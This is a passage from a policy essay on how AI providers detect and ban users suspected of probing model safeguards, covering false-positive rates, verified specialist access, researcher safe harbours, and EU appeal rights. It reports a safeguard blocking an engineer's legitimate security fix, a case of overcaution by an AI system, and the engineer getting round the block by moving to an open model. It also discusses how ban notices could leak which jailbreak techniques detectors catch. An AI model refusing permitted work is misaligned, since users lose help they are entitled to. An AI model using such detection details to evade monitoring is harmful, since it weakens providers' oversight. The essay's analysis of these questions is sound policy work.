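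The figures cover bans of every kind, so they provide very little information about suspected probers. They also can't be used to calculate a false positive rate for accounts, because Anthropic doesn't publish the number of innocent accounts.

A random sample would be much more informative. The provider could take 1,000 bans for suspected probing, whether or not the users had appealed, and give them to reviewers who didn't know the earlier decision. If the reviewers judged 3% of them to be wrong, the true share would probably lie between about 2% and 4%, apart from the reviewers' own errors. This would take much less work than reviewing 398,000 appeals.

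OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the data cover only the EU and count warnings as suspensions of service, so some users counted as suspended never lost access.

Social media companies reverse far more decisions. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates that in the second half of 2025 the largest online platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the complaints they resolved (17.7 million of 45.3 million). Most of these complaints went to TikTok, Meta and Google, and they could concern any kind of moderation, so the difference doesn't show that Anthropic bans people more accurately. A high reversal rate can mean that a company makes many mistakes or that it is willing to correct them.

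### Verified access for specialists

Providers would wrongly suspect fewer specialists if they knew who the specialists were. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber lets verified people and organisations use more of a model's defensive abilities, for example to analyse malware or test a fix. Its biology counterpart is open only to organisations. They get help with some dual-use work after OpenAI reviews the institution and the intended use. Neither programme ends monitoring or permits the most dangerous requests. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool", and says it expanded these programmes because automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

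Verification could make detection much more accurate. In an earlier example, a test with a 1% false positive rate flagged 99 probers and 100 of 10,000 specialists. If 8,000 of the specialists verified themselves and the provider judged them by a separate standard, the test would flag only 20 of the remaining 2,000. The share of correct flags would rise from about 50% to 83%. Verified users also get fewer blocks, and the provider can keep a stricter filter for everyone else.

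In *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a senior engineer who blogs as techtipsy argues against these programmes. The engineer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product they worked on. Claude found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. To get an exemption from Anthropic, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, hand over an identity document and give up any data retention exemption, with no guarantee of approval. The engineer instead used the open model GLM 5.3, which confirmed the problem, helped fix it and checked the fix.

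The delay seems the easiest of these complaints to answer, because people can apply before they need the access. Someone who only discovers that their ordinary work counts as sensitive when they are blocked can't apply early, but a provider could give them limited access for work on their own code while it considers their application. OpenAI already prompts some flagged users to apply, which at least tells them about the programme.

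The privacy complaint is harder to answer. A provider has good reason to keep records on users who get more dangerous help, because an attacker may obtain a verified account by fraud or theft. But security firms often hold their clients' secrets, so the people who most need the extra access may be the least able to let a provider store their data. OpenAI's policy is less strict than the one techtipsy describes. The company says trusted access doesn't automatically include zero data retention, but a customer can get separate approval for it.

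techtipsy also argues that criminals don't apply for permission, because they can use open models with no safeguards. This is a strong argument against blocking work that those models do equally well, as GLM 5.3 did here. It is weaker for abilities that only the most advanced closed models have, and OpenAI reserves its most sensitive ones for trusted users.

Verification also makes things worse for specialists who don't have it. In the example, 83% of flagged users outside the programme are probers, so a provider may reasonably treat a flagged specialist in that group with more suspicion than before. The specialists left out will often be hobbyists, students or employees of small firms. A biologist without an eligible organisation can't apply to OpenAI's biology programme.

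Approval also doesn't guarantee that an account won't be banned. OpenAI's approval applies to a particular person or organisation, project, model and product, so the same work may count as unauthorised in a different tool. If the forum user's report from June is accurate, OpenAI also banned someone it had already vetted. A person should at least review an approved account before it is closed.

### A safe harbour for researchers

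Verified access mainly serves people who use a model for security or biology work. But researchers who study the safeguards need to probe them, which is the behaviour that providers try to detect. Under Redwood Research's plan, the provider would consider suing anyone it banned for attempting a jailbreak.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued that fear of lawsuits and account suspensions was discouraging independent safety research. They asked AI companies to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect such researchers from losing their accounts. They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, or that researchers could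 appeal suspensions through a transparent process.

The technical promise is much harder to keep. A company can read a researcher's report before deciding whether to sue, but its detectors act during the research, when the researcher's requests may look just like an attacker's. If the company spared everyone who claimed to be a researcher, attackers would claim it too.

Advance registration would prevent many wrongful bans of researchers. A researcher could tell the provider which account they will use, for how long and on what subject, and agree to report any working jailbreak promptly. Under this safe harbour, the provider could keep the account open while still blocking dangerous answers, such as instructions for a weapon. If someone hadn't registered, reporting a jailbreak before any sanction would be much better evidence of good faith than explaining themselves after a ban.

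Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly moved towards giving selected people permission through verified access, bounties and invited testing. These programmes give some researchers a safe way to work, but the company still chooses who may examine its product. Longpre and colleagues had already objected to relying on company-run access for that reason. Researchers who expect to criticise the company are the most likely to be left out.

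### Reasons and appeals under EU law

A user in the European Union may have a legal right to an explanation. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store information for their users, to give reasons when they restrict someone over content that is illegal or breaks their terms. They must state the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, whether automation played a part and how to challenge it. Article 20 requires larger online platforms to handle complaints free of charge and doesn't let them decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets a user take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding.

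It is unclear how much of this applies to bans for private chatbot prompts. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, which a private conversation doesn't do. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its report, but says only that users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20.

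The outside bodies may not help much yet either. Appeals Centre Europe hears disputes about suspended accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026), but none of these is an AI chatbot service.

Designating ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) wouldn't in itself help someone whom OpenAI had banned for their prompts, because the DSA gives only platform users the right to complain. Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026) reported in April that the European Commission was considering whether to make this designation, which would bring duties such as risk assessments and audits. The category starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 185.6 million in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital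 Services Act (DSA)*.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, may help users contest a ban. Article 22 limits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company is allowed to make such decisions because a contract requires them, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A developer who loses a tool they use for work can reasonably argue that the effect is significant, but someone who used a chatbot for recipes probably can't.

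### How much to explain

Legal duties aside, a provider has a security reason to say little about a ban. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says only that the company "may" give a user details and reasons. It also warns that misuse of the complaints process can lead to further action. This warning is sensible against people who flood the system, but it could frighten an innocent person with a weak case.

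The worry about informing attackers is strongest for silent flags. Suppose a prober tries ten techniques, gets answers with all of them and then loses the account. If the ban notice identified the conversation that led to the ban, the prober would learn which technique was detected and could conclude that the others were safer. Explaining how the provider linked two accounts would similarly reveal which signals it uses, and might expose private information about the other account's owner.

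The worry is much weaker for visible blocks. The user already knows which requests the filter stopped, so a notice that mentions them reveals almost nothing new. A notice can also name the rule and the kind of activity without describing the detector. An innocent penetration tester could answer "You repeatedly asked for help breaking into computers in May" by sending a contract, for example. If the notice read only "Cyber abuse", the tester would have to guess which activity it meant. The television researcher apparently had little more than that to go on.

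When evidence is sensitive, the provider could give the user a summary and show the full record to an independent reviewer. The EU's highest court took a similar approach in a February 2025 case, in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used their data. If the company believed the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much the customer could see. For a suspected prober, the reviewer would also need the technical knowledge to recognise ordinary security work and the independence to overrule the provider.
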